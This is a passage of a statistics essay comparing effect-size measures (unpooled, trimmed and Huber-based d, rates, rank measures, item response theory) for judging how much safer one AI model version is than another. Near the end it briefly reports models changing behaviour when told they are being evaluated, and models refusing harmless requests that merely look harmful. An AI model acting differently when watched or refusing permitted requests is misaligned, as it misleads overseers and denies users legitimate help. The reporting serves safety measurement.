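Delacre and colleagues describe g* as theoretically unbiased for normal scores, but Shi and colleagues object that its correction is only approximate. The correction assumes that the average of two sample variances follows a chi-squared distribution, which is not exactly true, and ν has to be estimated. In their simulations with 10 observations per group and variances of 4 and 1, g* remained noticeably biased and its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The bias shrinks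 as samples grow, so it matters for a pilot test with a few dozen responses but hardly at all for a test with thousands.

### Is Shieh's d inconsistent?

Delacre and colleagues also reject Shieh's d because they consider it inconsistent. An estimator is consistent if it gets closer to its population value as the sample grows. Shieh's d meets the usual form of this definition, in which the groups grow in proportion. Delacre and colleagues themselves report that its bias and variance fall as the sample grows at a fixed ratio of group sizes. Aoki proves that e, which differs from Shieh's d only by the conversion factor and a small-sample correction, is consistent for a population value defined with a fixed ratio.

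Their complaint concerns data added to only one group. Increasing one group from 20 observations to 100 while the other stays at 20 triples the total sample, yet the relative bias and variance of Shieh's d can increase. The population value also changes. If the developer in the running example kept 1,000 responses from the new version and collected 99,000 from the old one, S would fall from 0.149 to 0.040. The converted index would rise to 0.40, close to Glass's d with the new version's spread, even though neither model had changed. This is a serious drawback for anyone using the number to describe the models, but saying that the estimand depends on allocation is clearer than calling the estimator inconsistent.

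### Whether an effect size should depend on allocation

Shieh thinks a standardised effect should depend on the group sizes. When variances differ, the variance of the difference in sample means depends on both the variances and the group sizes, and he sees no way to define a proper standardised effect without the group sizes. He considers the plain average of the variances intuitive but without theoretical justification, since it corresponds to the variance of the difference only when the groups are the same size. He adds that researchers already accept a similar dependence in R², the share of variation that a regression explains, which varies with the distribution of the predictors.

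Cumming (2013), in *Cohen's d needs to be readily interpretable*, replied that Shieh's denominator was right for calculating confidence intervals but wrong for describing an effect. Shieh's simulations support the first point. With normal scores and groups of 10 to 20, his 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.2% and 95.8% of the time.

In Cumming's example, IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population and 7.5 in a sect, and the means differ by 5 points. Shieh's d is 0.211 with 15 people in each group, 0.181 with 10 from the general population and 20 from the sect, and 0.222 with those numbers reversed. Cumming would divide by the general population's standard deviation and report 0.33 in every case. The "fatal flaws" he saw in Shieh's d are that it is only half of Cohen's d when group sizes and variances are equal, and that its unit of measurement changes with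 the sample sizes, which makes it unusable in meta-analysis.

Converting to the d scale removes the halving. In the IQ example it gives 0.42 for equal groups, the same as unpooled d. But the result still depends on the sample sizes, and the other two splits give 0.38 and 0.47. If two safety institutes tested the same pair of models with opposite splits of 4,000 and 1,000 responses, they would report converted indices of 0.35 and 0.26, and a reader could easily conclude that the institutes disagreed about the models.

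Vandekar and colleagues intend this dependence, because they want S to reflect every feature of a study that affects its power to detect a difference, including allocation. Brandmaier (2026) gives this view some support in *Rethinking Cohen's d*, which proposes that the letter d should stand for "detectability", because the value depends on the precision of the measuring instrument and the study design as well as on the size of the effect. For instance, a judge model that adds random noise to its scores lowers d without any change in the models it grades, so d doesn't describe only the two groups. However, Brandmaier also shows how to adjust d for unreliable measurement, with meta-analysis as one of the uses, which suggests that comparisons across studies are better with less of this dependence.

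The argument from power supports S but not the converted index. In the running example, moving from equal groups to 4,000 old and 1,000 new responses lowers S from 0.149 to 0.141. S should fall, because the average response now contributes less to detecting the difference. A test with this split needs about 397 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 353 for an even split. The converted index rises from 0.30 to 0.35, so someone who read it as a measure of power would think the uneven design was better. The conversion factor adjusts for unequal group sizes as though the variances were equal, so when they differ, the converted index still depends on which version supplied more data.

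S is most useful for planning, when the split of responses between versions is still to be decided. S is largest when each version's share is proportional to its standard deviation, which here means about 62% for the old version. That split raises S to 0.154 and lowers the required total to about 333. Unpooled d is better for describing how much the models differ once the data are in, because it doesn't change with the split.

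### Whose spread the denominator describes

Unpooled d has its own problem of interpretation. Delacre and colleagues report an objection by Grissom and Kim that the average of two variances belongs to an artificial population. In the running example, the average variance is 7.2, but neither version has that variance. Cumming says the standardiser should be the spread of some meaningful population, which leads to the same criticism.

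The objection is correct, but it applies equally to pooled d and the converted index, which also use averages of the two variances. Unpooled d at least uses the same average in every study. Delacre and colleagues accept the artificial population because of this consistency and because the estimator performs well in simulation. An evaluator who finds that population too abstract can use Glass's d, which is easier to interpret. Here it means that the new version's mean is lower by 0.25 of the old version's standard deviation.

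Shi and colleagues instead propose dividing by the geometric mean of the two standard deviations (the square root of their product). This allows an exactly unbiased estimate for normal scores, and in the running example it gives 0.32. But the geometric mean becomes very small when either group hardly varies. In one of the 37 studies they reanalysed, it raised the effect from 3.44 to 10.5. A successful safety intervention would inflate the effect in the same way. If the new version gave one harmful response per thousand, unpooled d would be 0.52 and the geometric version 1.17. If it gave none, unpooled d would still be 0.52, but the geometric version would require division by zero.

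### A fixed baseline for a series of versions

Developers often compare several successive versions of a model, and a baseline standard deviation then has an advantage over any average, because the effect sizes for the steps add up to the effect size for the whole improvement. Suppose three versions give 12%, 4% and 1% harmful responses. With the first version's standard deviation as the unit throughout, the first step is 0.25, the second is 0.09 and the whole improvement is 0.34. Unpooled d uses a different denominator for each pair of versions. Its steps are 0.30 and 0.19, which sum to 0.49, but it gives 0.46 for the whole improvement.

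The fixed unit is valid only while the prompts and the judge stay the same. If the developer changes the judge, the new judge must rescore the first version's responses, and if the prompts change, the developer must run the first version again. Cumming mentions the possibility of pooling the standard deviation over all the control samples in a series of studies. The developer could do the same by rerunning the first version in every round of testing and pooling its standard deviations, which would make the unit more precise. The extra effort is worthwhile because any error in the baseline carries over into every later comparison. Delacre and colleagues found that only more data from the control group reduces the bias of Glass's d.

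A very safe first version makes a poor baseline. If it gave one harmful response in 1,000 and its successor gave 40, Glass's d for the deterioration would be 1.23. If the first version had happened to give two harmful responses, the figure would be 0.85. Glass's d also depends on the direction of change. It would be only 0.20 for an improvement from 40 harmful responses to one, whereas unpooled d is 0.28 in both directions. A fixed baseline therefore suits a series whose first version fails often enough for its standard deviation to be well estimated, and unpooled d is safer for other series.

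A fixed baseline standard deviation also keeps a new version's worst outputs out of the denominator. Suppose the scale has no ceiling and one of the new version's 40 harmful responses scores 1,000 instead of 10. Its mean rises from 0.4 to 1.39, above the old version's 1.2. Glass's d, which divides by the old version's standard deviation, changes from 0.25 to −0.06, where a negative value means the new version is worse. Unpooled d changes from 0.30 to −0.01, which is almost zero because the extreme score also multiplies the average variance by about 70.

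## The case for estimators that limit the pull of extreme scores

A fixed baseline keeps a new version's worst outputs out of the denominator, but the numerator is still a difference in means, so a single score can reverse the result. Algina, Keselman and Penfield (2005), in *An alternative to Cohen's standardized mean difference effect size*, replace the means with trimmed means and the standard deviation with a version that limits extreme scores. They argue that the result measures the separation between two populations better than Cohen's d does. Wilcox (2022) explains in *One-Way and Two-Way ANOVA* that a small change in a distribution can have a large effect on its mean and variance, so a few extreme scores can hide a large difference among the rest.

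Suppose that 90% of one version's scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 10% from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100. The overall variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so the standard deviation is 3.30. If the other version's scores have the same distribution moved up by one unit, d is 1/3.30 = 0.30. Without the widely scattered 10% in each version, d would be 1.

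If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.30 would put about 62% of the higher-scoring version's scores above the lower-scoring version's median. In the mixture, 81% are above it, close to the 84% that a d of 1 would imply. The trimmed d for the same shift is 0.89, which implies 81%, so it describes the separation much better in this case.

### Trimmed means and Winsorised variances

To calculate a 20% trimmed mean, an analyst sorts the scores, drops the lowest 20% and the highest 20%, and averages the rest. Winsorising keeps all the scores but moves the extreme ones inwards. The analyst replaces each score in the bottom 20% with the lowest score that trimming would keep, does the same at the top, and calculates the variance of the altered scores. Trimmed d is then

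trimmed d = 0.642 × (trimmed mean₁ − trimmed mean₂) / Winsorised standard deviation

The constant corrects for the spread that Winsorising removes. In a standard normal distribution, 20% of scores lie beyond 0.842 on each side. After Winsorising moves them to those cut-offs, they contribute 0.4 × 0.842² = 0.283 to the variance. The middle 60% contribute 0.129, so the total is 0.412 and its square root is 0.642. With the constant included, trimmed d equals Cohen's d when scores are normal with equal variances.

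The denominator can pool the two Winsorised variances or use one group's alone, just as with ordinary d. Keselman, Algina and Fradette (2005), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for Effect Size in the Two-Group Case*, pool them but leave out the constant, which makes their values about 56% larger. Wilcox includes a constant but prints the divisor for the variance as 0.642 instead of the correct 0.412, so the printed formula gives an effect about 25% too large. A report that gives a trimmed effect size should therefore state which constant it used.

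A single extreme score can lower d even as it widens the gap between the means. Suppose the old version's ten scores are 1 to 10 and the new version's are 3 to 12. The means differ by 2, both standard deviations are 3.03, and d is 0.66 (new minus old). If the new version's highest score changes from 12 to 112, the gap between the means grows from 2 to 12, but the pooled standard deviation grows from 3.03 to 23.6, so d falls to 0.51.

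Trimming removes two scores from each end of each group, leaving 3 to 8 for the old version (mean 5.5) and 5 to 10 for the new version (mean 7.5). Winsorising turns the old scores into 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, which have a standard deviation of 2.17. The new version's Winsorised scores have the same standard deviation, so trimmed d is 0.642 × 2/2.17 = 0.59. Changing the highest score from 12 to 112 doesn't affect this value, because trimming drops that score and Winsorising replaces it with 10. Trimmed d is lower than the original d of 0.66 because the constant 0.642 makes the two measures agree only for normally distributed scores, and these scores are evenly spaced.

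The extreme score would raise the old version's ordinary standard deviation from 0.66 to 3.96, so dividing by that standard deviation would not protect the estimate here.

### Huber's M-estimator

Trimming discards the same share of scores whether or not any of them are extreme. Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, proposed an estimator in 1964 that reduces a score's influence only when it lies far from the rest. It is the value m that solves

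Σ ψ((xᵢ − m)/s) = 0

where s is a measure of spread and

ψ(u) = u if |u| ≤ k, and k × sign(u) otherwise

The mean solves the same equation with ψ(u) = u for every score, so a score's pull on it grows with its distance from the centre. With Huber's ψ, the pull stops growing k units from the centre. The estimator approaches the mean as the tuning constant k grows, and the median as k approaches zero. Analysts often choose k = 1.345, which makes the estimator's variance only about 5% larger than the mean's when scores are normal.

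Without s, the cut-off would depend on the units of the scores. The standard deviation would be a poor choice for s, since an extreme score would inflate it and widen the cut-off. A common alternative is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.483 makes it match the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed.

Software usually solves the equation by repeated weighting. It starts from the median, gives a weight of 1 to every score within the cut-off and a weight of k/|u| to every score beyond it, and calculates the weighted mean. It then recalculates the weights around that mean and repeats the process until the result stops changing.

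In the small case, the new version's median is 7.5 and the median absolute deviation is 2.5, so s is 3.71 and the cut-off lies 4.99 points from the centre. The score of 112 is 104.5 points away and gets a weight of 0.048. The other nine scores get a weight of 1. The weighted mean is 7.55, and further rounds don't change it at two decimal places. The old version's Huber estimate is 5.5, so the gap is 2.05, compared with 2.00 before the highest score changed. If that score had been 1,112, the gap would still be 2.05.

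Other M-estimators ignore distant scores completely. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), which covers robust estimates of test-takers' ability, presents the Huber weights alongside those of the biweight, which fall smoothly to zero and remain zero for more distant scores. In the small case, a biweight estimate would give 112 no weight. The new version's centre would then be 7, the midpoint of the other nine scores, and the gap would shrink from 2 to 1.5. If higher scores mean more harm, the new version would look less harmful even though its worst response had become far worse.

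In large samples, the variance of the Huber estimate is V/n, with

V = s² × E[ψ(u)²] / (share of scores within the cut-off)²

where u = (x − m)/s. This is the sandwich formula J⁻¹KJ⁻¹ again. K is the average squared pull of a score. J depends on the share of scores within the cut-off because only those scores change their pull when m moves slightly. The simple formula ignores uncertainty about s, which is valid for symmetric distributions. With skewed scores, an error in s also shifts m, so the full sandwich must include the estimating equation for s.

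For the mixture of normal distributions, V is about 1.45 for the Huber estimator and 10.9 for the mean. The Huber estimator is therefore much more precise, even though both estimate the same value when the distribution is symmetric.

### An outlier-resistant version of the robust index

Because the Huber estimate is an M-estimator with a sandwich variance, it can replace the mean in the robust effect size index. For two versions,

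S = (m₁ − m₂) / √(V₁/π₁ + V₂/π₂)

where π₁ and π₂ are again the shares of responses from each version. In the small case, changing 12 to 112 lowers S from 0.330 to 0.254 when the index uses means, but only to 0.316 when it uses Huber estimates. (These figures use n − 1 in the variances.) The index is then robust to misspecification because of the sandwich variance and resistant to outliers because of the estimator.

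Trimmed d divides by the spread of individual scores, whereas this version of S divides by the spread of the estimator, which Zhang and colleagues define for a single target as the standard deviation of √n times the estimate. For ordinary means in equal groups, the two differ only by a factor of 2. The distinction matters for other estimators because their precision depends on more than the standard deviation of the scores.

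The table shows each measure for a one-unit shift between two groups of equal size, with S doubled to put it on the scale of d.

| Measure | Normal scores | 90/10 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Trimmed d | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| S from means, doubled | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| S from Huber estimates, doubled | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| S from trimmed means, doubled | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Even with normal scores, the three versions of S differ for the same shift and spread. The Huber estimate and the trimmed mean are slightly less precise than the mean under normality, which makes their S smaller. This dependence on precision is useful for planning a test. In the mixture, an 80% chance of detecting the shift would require about 342 responses in total with means and about 46 with Huber estimates. But when S is used to describe the models, two teams with identical scores can report different effects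 because they chose different estimators.

Wilcox's measure looks like S but standardises by the spread of scores. It is Shieh's d with trimmed means and rescaled Winsorised variances substituted for the usual means and variances. In the small case it is 0.295, half of trimmed d. An S computed from trimmed means would be about 7% smaller, because the variance of a trimmed mean is based on the Winsorised variance divided by 0.36, while Wilcox's measure divides it by 0.412. Like Shieh's d, Wilcox's measure depends on allocation.

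### Robust regression and the RESI package

An analyst who wants to adjust for other variables needs a regression. Huber regression applies ψ to the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. It limits the pull of an unusual score but not of an unusual predictor value. In a regression that adjusts for prompt length, one extremely long prompt can pull the fitted line close to its own score, which leaves it with a small residual. This problem doesn't arise when model version is the only predictor.

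MM-estimation works in two stages. The analyst first finds the coefficients that minimise a measure of residual spread that can tolerate bad values in almost half the data. The analyst then keeps that spread fixed and re-estimates the coefficients with a more efficient ψ, usually one that gives distant residuals no weight. To get the effect size S, the analyst divides the coefficient for the model version by its sandwich standard error and by √n.

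According to its change log, the RESI package has supported this since version 1.4.2 by accepting fits from lmrob and glmrob, two functions in the R package robustbase (Maechler, Todorov and colleagues, 2024, *Package 'robustbase'*). The function lmrob fits MM regressions, and glmrob fits robust versions of models such as logistic regression. For both, RESI defaults to the sandwich variance that comes with the robust fit. The usual sandwich function doesn't support glmrob, so if a user requests it for a glmrob fit, RESI switches to the built-in variance and displays a warning.

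The confidence intervals are less developed. The manual by Jones and colleagues lists a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples as the default for both kinds of robust fit, and the function for the faster formula-based intervals accepts only ordinary linear and generalised linear models. The package's simulation tools don't cover lmrob or glmrob either. The theory supports an outlier-resistant S, but little direct evidence shows how its intervals behave in small tests.

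Robust regression may also change nothing, or fail, when scores are yes-or-no. When the model version is the only predictor, glmrob's standard method gives the same odds as ordinary logistic regression. The method limits the pull of each response, then subtracts the average effect of that limit under the model. With only two possible scores, this correction restores the observed rates, so S stays at 0.141 in the running example. An lmrob fit to the same scores would break down because most of them are zero, which leaves no usable resistant measure of spread to divide by.

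### How reliable the confidence intervals are

The usual confidence interval for Cohen's d comes from the noncentral t distribution, which describes the t statistic when a real difference exists. The interval assumes that errors in the mean and standard deviation are independent of each other. With skewed scores the two errors are linked, as they are for Glass's d in the running example.

Algina, Keselman and Penfield (2006), in *Confidence Intervals For An Effect Size When Variances Are Not Equal*, compared these intervals with percentile bootstrap intervals, which take the middle 95% of the resampled effect sizes. They standardised the effects by one group's spread, used 600 resamples per interval and simulated 5,000 datasets for each setting. The scores came from a normal distribution and three non-normal ones, with skewness up to 4.9 and very heavy tails, and the effects ranged from 0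 to 1.6. The table gives the range of coverage, which is the share of intervals that contained the true value and should be 95%.

| Effect size | Interval | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary d | Noncentral t | 74.9% | 95.9% |
| Trimmed d | Noncentral t | 86.0% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary d | Percentile bootstrap | 82.4% | 95.0% |
| Trimmed d | Percentile bootstrap | 93.9% | 96.9% |

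Only trimmed d with the bootstrap was reliable throughout, and its test was harder in one respect. Its figures come from settings where one group had eight times the variance of the other, and in some of these the groups differed in size. The other three combinations were tested with a variance ratio of four and groups of equal size.

With heavy-tailed, skewed scores and an effect of 1.6, coverage of the ordinary noncentral t interval fell from 83.7% with 20 observations per group to 74.9% with 100. The method underestimates the variability of d in such data, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

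The failures were much milder for smaller effects, which are more typical of the examples so far. At an effect of 0.4, coverage for ordinary d never fell below 91.8% with the noncentral t interval or 91.5% with the bootstrap. An evaluator with an effect of about 0.3 therefore benefits less from switching than the worst cases suggest.

Keselman and colleagues tested whether the amount of trimming affects the coverage of confidence intervals. In 480 settings with equal groups of 20 to 100 observations, they trimmed 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% from each end. Coverage averaged 94.9% for all four amounts and stayed between 92.5% and 97.5% in every setting. An evaluator who doesn't want to discard 40% of the responses could therefore trim far fewer without making the intervals less reliable, as long as extreme scores are rarer than the share trimmed.

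They also tested seven methods that trim more from the longer tail. These gave good coverage on average, but for some, coverage fell below 92.5% in groups of 20 with skewed scores. In a safety test, the longer tail usually contains the most harmful outputs, so these methods would mainly remove those outputs.

Wilcox found that a percentile bootstrap also works for the trimmed version of Shieh's d. With two groups of 20 or 40 and no real difference, tests at the 5% level gave false positives 4.0% to 5.6% of the time.

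None of these simulations guarantees that an outlier won't affect an interval in a very small test. In the small case, a bootstrap sample of the new version has a 7% chance of including the score of 112 at least three times. Trimming removes only two high scores, so at least one copy would remain. If the denominator used the old version's Winsorised spread, these resamples would produce the largest effects and determine the upper end of a 95% interval, so the interval would be unstable even though the estimate of 0.59 would be stable.

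### A different target under skew

The coverage figures for ordinary and trimmed d describe how well each estimates a different quantity. The mean, the trimmed mean and the Huber estimate have the same target when a distribution is symmetric but different targets when it is skewed, and more data does not remove the difference. If the two versions' scores have the same skewed shape and differ only by a constant shift, all three still estimate the same gap. But a change to a model can alter the shape of its score distribution, for example by removing severe outputs while making mild ones more common.

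The measures can then rank the two versions differently. Suppose the old version's harm scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most are low and a few are high. The new version's scores are spread symmetrically around 0.9. The mean falls by 0.1, which is an improvement. But the old version's 20% trimmed mean is about 0.76 and its Huber estimate is about 0.83, so the new version is worse on both outlier-resistant measures.

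Algina and colleagues accept that the targets differ and argue for the robust one. They think researchers with non-normal data should want a quantity that a few observations cannot dominate, and that estimating the usual one is a mistake, or at least shortsighted. They are right that the mean can be far from a typical score, but an evaluator may not want to know the typical score. Unlike a trimmed mean, the mean is proportional to total harm if the scale measures harm in equal units, so replacing one with the other changes the question as well as the method. The argument for limiting the pull of extreme scores is strongest when those scores are errors, such as when a judge model returns 112 on a scale that ends at 12.

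Algina and colleagues also point out that unequal variances can come from a factor that the analysis has left out, and that it is better to model this factor than to use a method that tolerates unequal variances. The same reasoning applies to heavy tails. In the 90/10 mixture, the widely scattered scores might all come from one category of prompts. If that category were analysed separately, the one-unit shift would give a d of 0.1 for it and 1 for the other prompts. Neither the overall d of 0.30 nor the trimmed value of 0.89 would show this difference.

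## The case for rates, raw differences and rank-based measures

The measures in the last three sections all divide by some form of spread. Anyone deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know how often it causes harm, and the rate of harmful responses measures this directly. The objection to standardising is old. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020) quotes the statistician John Tukey, who said "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for using correlation coefficients instead of unstandardised regression coefficients. The paper also cites an argument from epidemiology that standardised coefficients largely reflect the variance in the sample, which depends heavily on the study's design. In safety testing, harm is also often rare, and standardising can make a large fall in a rare harm look negligible.

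### A tenfold fall in risk

Suppose the old version gives one harmful response in 1,000 and the new version gives one in 10,000. A yes-or-no score with rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the two variances are 0.000999 and 0.0001. The square root of their average is 0.0234, so d is 0.0009/0.0234, or about 0.04, which is a fifth of Cohen's threshold for a small effect. The robust effect size index from a logistic regression is even lower, about 0.016.

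Yet the risk has fallen tenfold. If the developer serves ten million responses a day and the test prompts resemble real use, harmful responses drop from 10,000 a day to 1,000. Even going from one harmful response in 1,000 to none would raise d only to 0.045, so no improvement to this model could reach 0.2, Cohen's threshold for a small effect.

Cohen had a separate measure for comparing two proportions, called h:

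h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The arcsine transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the sampling variance of a transformed proportion roughly 1/n whatever the rate. Two gaps with the same h are therefore about equally easy to detect. Cohen gave h the same thresholds as d, with 0.2 counting as a small effect. In the rare-harm example, h is only 0.063 − 0.020 = 0.043, so it doesn't solve the problem.

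The table compares this case with the running example and with a two-point fall in a very common harm. The last two rows show rank-based measures, explained below.

| Measure | 12% to 4% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 50% to 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful responses per 1,000 | 80 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Risk ratio (old/new) | 3.0 | 10 | 1.04 |
| Odds ratio (old/new) | 3.3 | 10 | 1.08 |
| Cohen's d | 0.30 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
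| Cohen's h | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| S from the difference in log-odds | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Cliff's delta | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.02 |
| Vargha–Delaney A | 0.54 | 0.5005 | 0.51 |

The values of d and h are almost the same for a tenfold fall in a rare harm as for a change from 50% to 48%, which few people would notice. The raw difference and Cliff's delta are about 22 times as large for the change from 50% to 48% as for the tenfold fall. Only the two ratios show a clearly larger effect for the tenfold fall.

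### Differences, ratios and odds

The risk difference is one rate minus the other, and the risk ratio is one rate divided by the other. Neither is enough alone, because very different pairs of rates can give the same value. When a rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the risk ratio is 10 and the risk difference is 0.9 per thousand. A fall from one in a million to one in ten million has the same ratio, and a fall from 50% to 49.91% has the same difference. Reporting both rates lets readers work out either measure.

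The odds ratio compares the number of harmful responses per harmless one. It nearly equals the risk ratio when harm is rare, but for common outcomes it is further from 1 than the risk ratio and easy to misread. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models inside several scaffolds, which are programs that manage a model's calls and combine its answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate calls, lowered the share of safe responses from 75.9% to 68.6%. The regression gave an odds ratio of 0.64. A reader who mistook that for a risk ratio would think safe responses had fallen by 36%, when they fell by about 10%. The paper also reports the risk difference and the number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the risk difference. Here it is 14, meaning one extra unsafe response for every 14 queries.

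The equivalent for an improvement is the number of responses per harmful one avoided, about 13 in the running example and 1,111 in the rare-harm example. *Has the Time Come to Stop Using the “Standardised Mean Difference”?* (Cuijpers, 2021) recommends such figures for psychotherapy research, partly because standardised differences are hard to explain to non-researchers.

Rates still need confidence intervals, and these are wide when harms are rare. If the old version gave 10 harmful responses to 10,000 prompts and the new version gave 1, the usual approximation would put the risk ratio between about 1.3 and 78. The interval for the difference would run from 0.25 to 1.55 fewer harmful responses per thousand prompts. If the new version gave none, the ratio would require division by zero, but the difference could still be calculated.

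Graded scores have no single rate. An evaluator can report the difference in mean points or the share of responses at or above a chosen severity threshold, as in the agent benchmark that counted scores of 3 or more out of 5. A change from 3 to 5 doesn't affect that share, but it would show up in an average over the worst outputs.

### Ranks and ties

Rank-based measures use only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether the step from 1 to 2 on a rubric is as serious as the step from 4 to 5. They compare a random response from one version with a random response from the other. The probability of superiority is the chance that the first response scores higher.

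In the running example, the old version scores worse whenever its response is harmful and the new version's isn't, which happens in 0.12 × 0.96 = 11.5% of pairs. The new version scores worse in 0.04 × 0.88 = 3.5% of pairs. The other 85% are ties, and the measures differ in how they treat ties.

Cliff's delta subtracts one share from the other, which gives 0.115 − 0.035 = 0.08. Ties count as zero, and delta runs from −1 to 1. *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* (Vargha and Delaney, 2000) proposed the measure A for any scores that can be put in order. A counts each tie as half a win, so here it is 0.115 + 0.425 = 0.54. A value of 0.5 means that neither version tends to score higher. A always equals (delta + 1)/2, so the two measures contain the same information.

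An A of 0.54 doesn't mean that the old version is worse in 54% of pairs, because A counts each tie as half. *Effect size measures in a two-independent-samples case with nonnormal and nonhomogeneous data* (Li, 2015) makes this mistake in an example with four scores in each group. It describes an A of 0.9375 as a 93.75% chance of a higher score, but the first group is strictly higher in only 14 of the 16 pairs, or 87.5%. Safety scores have far more ties, so it is clearer to report the shares of pairs in which the old version is worse, better and tied.

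For yes-or-no scores, Cliff's delta adds nothing to the rates, because p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁) simplifies to p₁ − p₂, the risk difference. With graded scores, its sign can differ from that of the difference in means. Suppose the old version scores 5 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the new version scores 1 on 20% and 0 on the rest. The mean falls from 0.25 to 0.20. But the old version scores worse in 5% of pairs and the new version in 19%, so delta is −0.14 and the new version looks worse. The right conclusion depends on whether one response scored 5 is worse than four scored 1, which can't be determined from ranks.

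The usual labels for delta are also unreliable. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which describes a way to audit the brands that language models recommend, calls a delta negligible below 0.147, medium from 0.33 and large from 0.474. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which compares judge scores for adjacent model tiers, uses the same cutoffs. By these cutoffs, the delta in the running example is negligible, although the d falls between small and medium.

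*Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure* (Meissel and Yao, 2024) explains where the thresholds come from. It treats delta as the share of two distributions that doesn't overlap, then looks up the d at which two normal distributions have the same non-overlap. But delta and non-overlap are different quantities. Two normal distributions with a d of 0.5 have a non-overlap of 33% and a delta of only 0.28. Li instead gives thresholds for A of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71, which correspond to deltas of 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42. A delta of 0.30 is therefore medium by Li's thresholds but small by the earlier ones.

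A d calculated directly can differ from one converted from delta because means and ranks measure different things, so the difference is not evidence of bias. Meissel and Yao nevertheless use the conversion to measure bias in d. In their example of teachers' ratings at two schools, d is 0.31 when calculated directly and 0.16 when converted from delta, and they conclude that the direct figure is too high. The same conversion would turn the running example's 0.30 into 0.10, even though 0.30 is the exact value of d for those rates.

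### What Li's simulation compared

Li's simulation is often relevant to this choice because it compared rank-based and standardised measures side by side. The measures were d, trimmed d (with and without its constant), the correlation between score and group, a probability of superiority that assumes normal scores, and A. Li combined six distributions, three total sample sizes from 50 to 300, three ways of splitting the sample between the groups, three ratios of standard deviations (0.25, 1 and 4) and five true values of d from 0 to 1.5. He simulated 10,000 datasets for each of the resulting 810 conditions. One distribution was normal, two were symmetric with heavy tails, two were skewed, and one was the 90/10 mixture described in the previous section.

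He counted an estimate as acceptable if its average was within 10% of the true value.

| Measure | Share of conditions within 10% |
|---|---|
| A | 95.1% |
| Trimmed d | 84.7% |
| Probability of superiority, assuming normality | 80.0% |
| Cohen's d | 31.9% |
| Correlation between score and group | 25.9% |

The two forms of trimmed d had the same percentage bias because they differ only by a constant. Li recommends A or trimmed d when scores are not normal or variances differ, and advises against reporting d without a warning.

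The comparison favours A partly because the 10% rule is much easier for A to meet. When the true d is 0.2, the true A is 0.56, and an estimate of 0.51 meets the rule even though it shows almost no difference. An estimate of d must lie between 0.18 and 0.22 to meet the same rule.

Second, Li set the true values for normal scores and then transformed the scores to make them non-normal. For three of the five non-normal distributions, the transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it can't change A. It does change the means and standard deviations, and therefore the population value of d. In one worked example he calls a d of −0.135 highly inaccurate because the true effect is 0.50, but 0.50 describes the scores before the transformation. The simulation is good evidence that A can recover a difference hidden by a distorted scale, but not that d estimates its own population value badly,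 which is what Delacre and colleagues tested.

### A common scale from item response theory

Item response theory offers a different way to put scores on a common scale. Psychologists developed it for exams in which people answer different questions. It estimates an ability for each test-taker, along with a difficulty and a discrimination for each question. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Their model is

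P(model m passes item j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)])

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time, and a higher discrimination makes the chance of passing rise more steeply with ability. "Ability" means only the tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards, such as a refusal.

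On this scale, a change can be large even when the failure is rare. For an item with a discrimination of 1, cutting the odds of failure tenfold takes a gain of 2.3 units. Estimates also stay on the same scale when models answer different items from the same calibrated benchmark, so a developer could change some of the prompts without rerunning the first version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the scale to measure how models' behaviour changed when the models were told that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The median gain in estimated ability was 1.69 when the instruction applied to every item.

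However, the method still uses a standardiser. The researchers assumed that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, so the unit is roughly one standard deviation of ability among the models used for calibration. This unit reflects how much models differ from one another rather than how much one model's responses vary, and it would change if a different set of models were used.

Rare failures are still hard to measure. An item's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. If two items have the same discrimination, one that a model passes 99.9% of the time gives about 1/250 as much information as one it passes half the time. Harder items help, but only if they test the same underlying tendency.

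Safety benchmarks often don't measure the same thing. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of eight benchmarks, a single factor explained just 47% of the variance between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that merely look harmful. A single safety score would partly cancel out these opposing results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly argues that safety benchmarks measure different kinds of harm rather than one shared competence.

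Even one benchmark may need several scales. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 AI models' responses to HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. They hid some responses and measured how well statistical models predicted them. The best statistical model with a single ability had a loss of 0.322 (lower is better), compared with 0.258 for one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. They could not run the same test on three other refusal datasets because the AI models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, leaving too little variation.

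### Equal gaps and unequal harm

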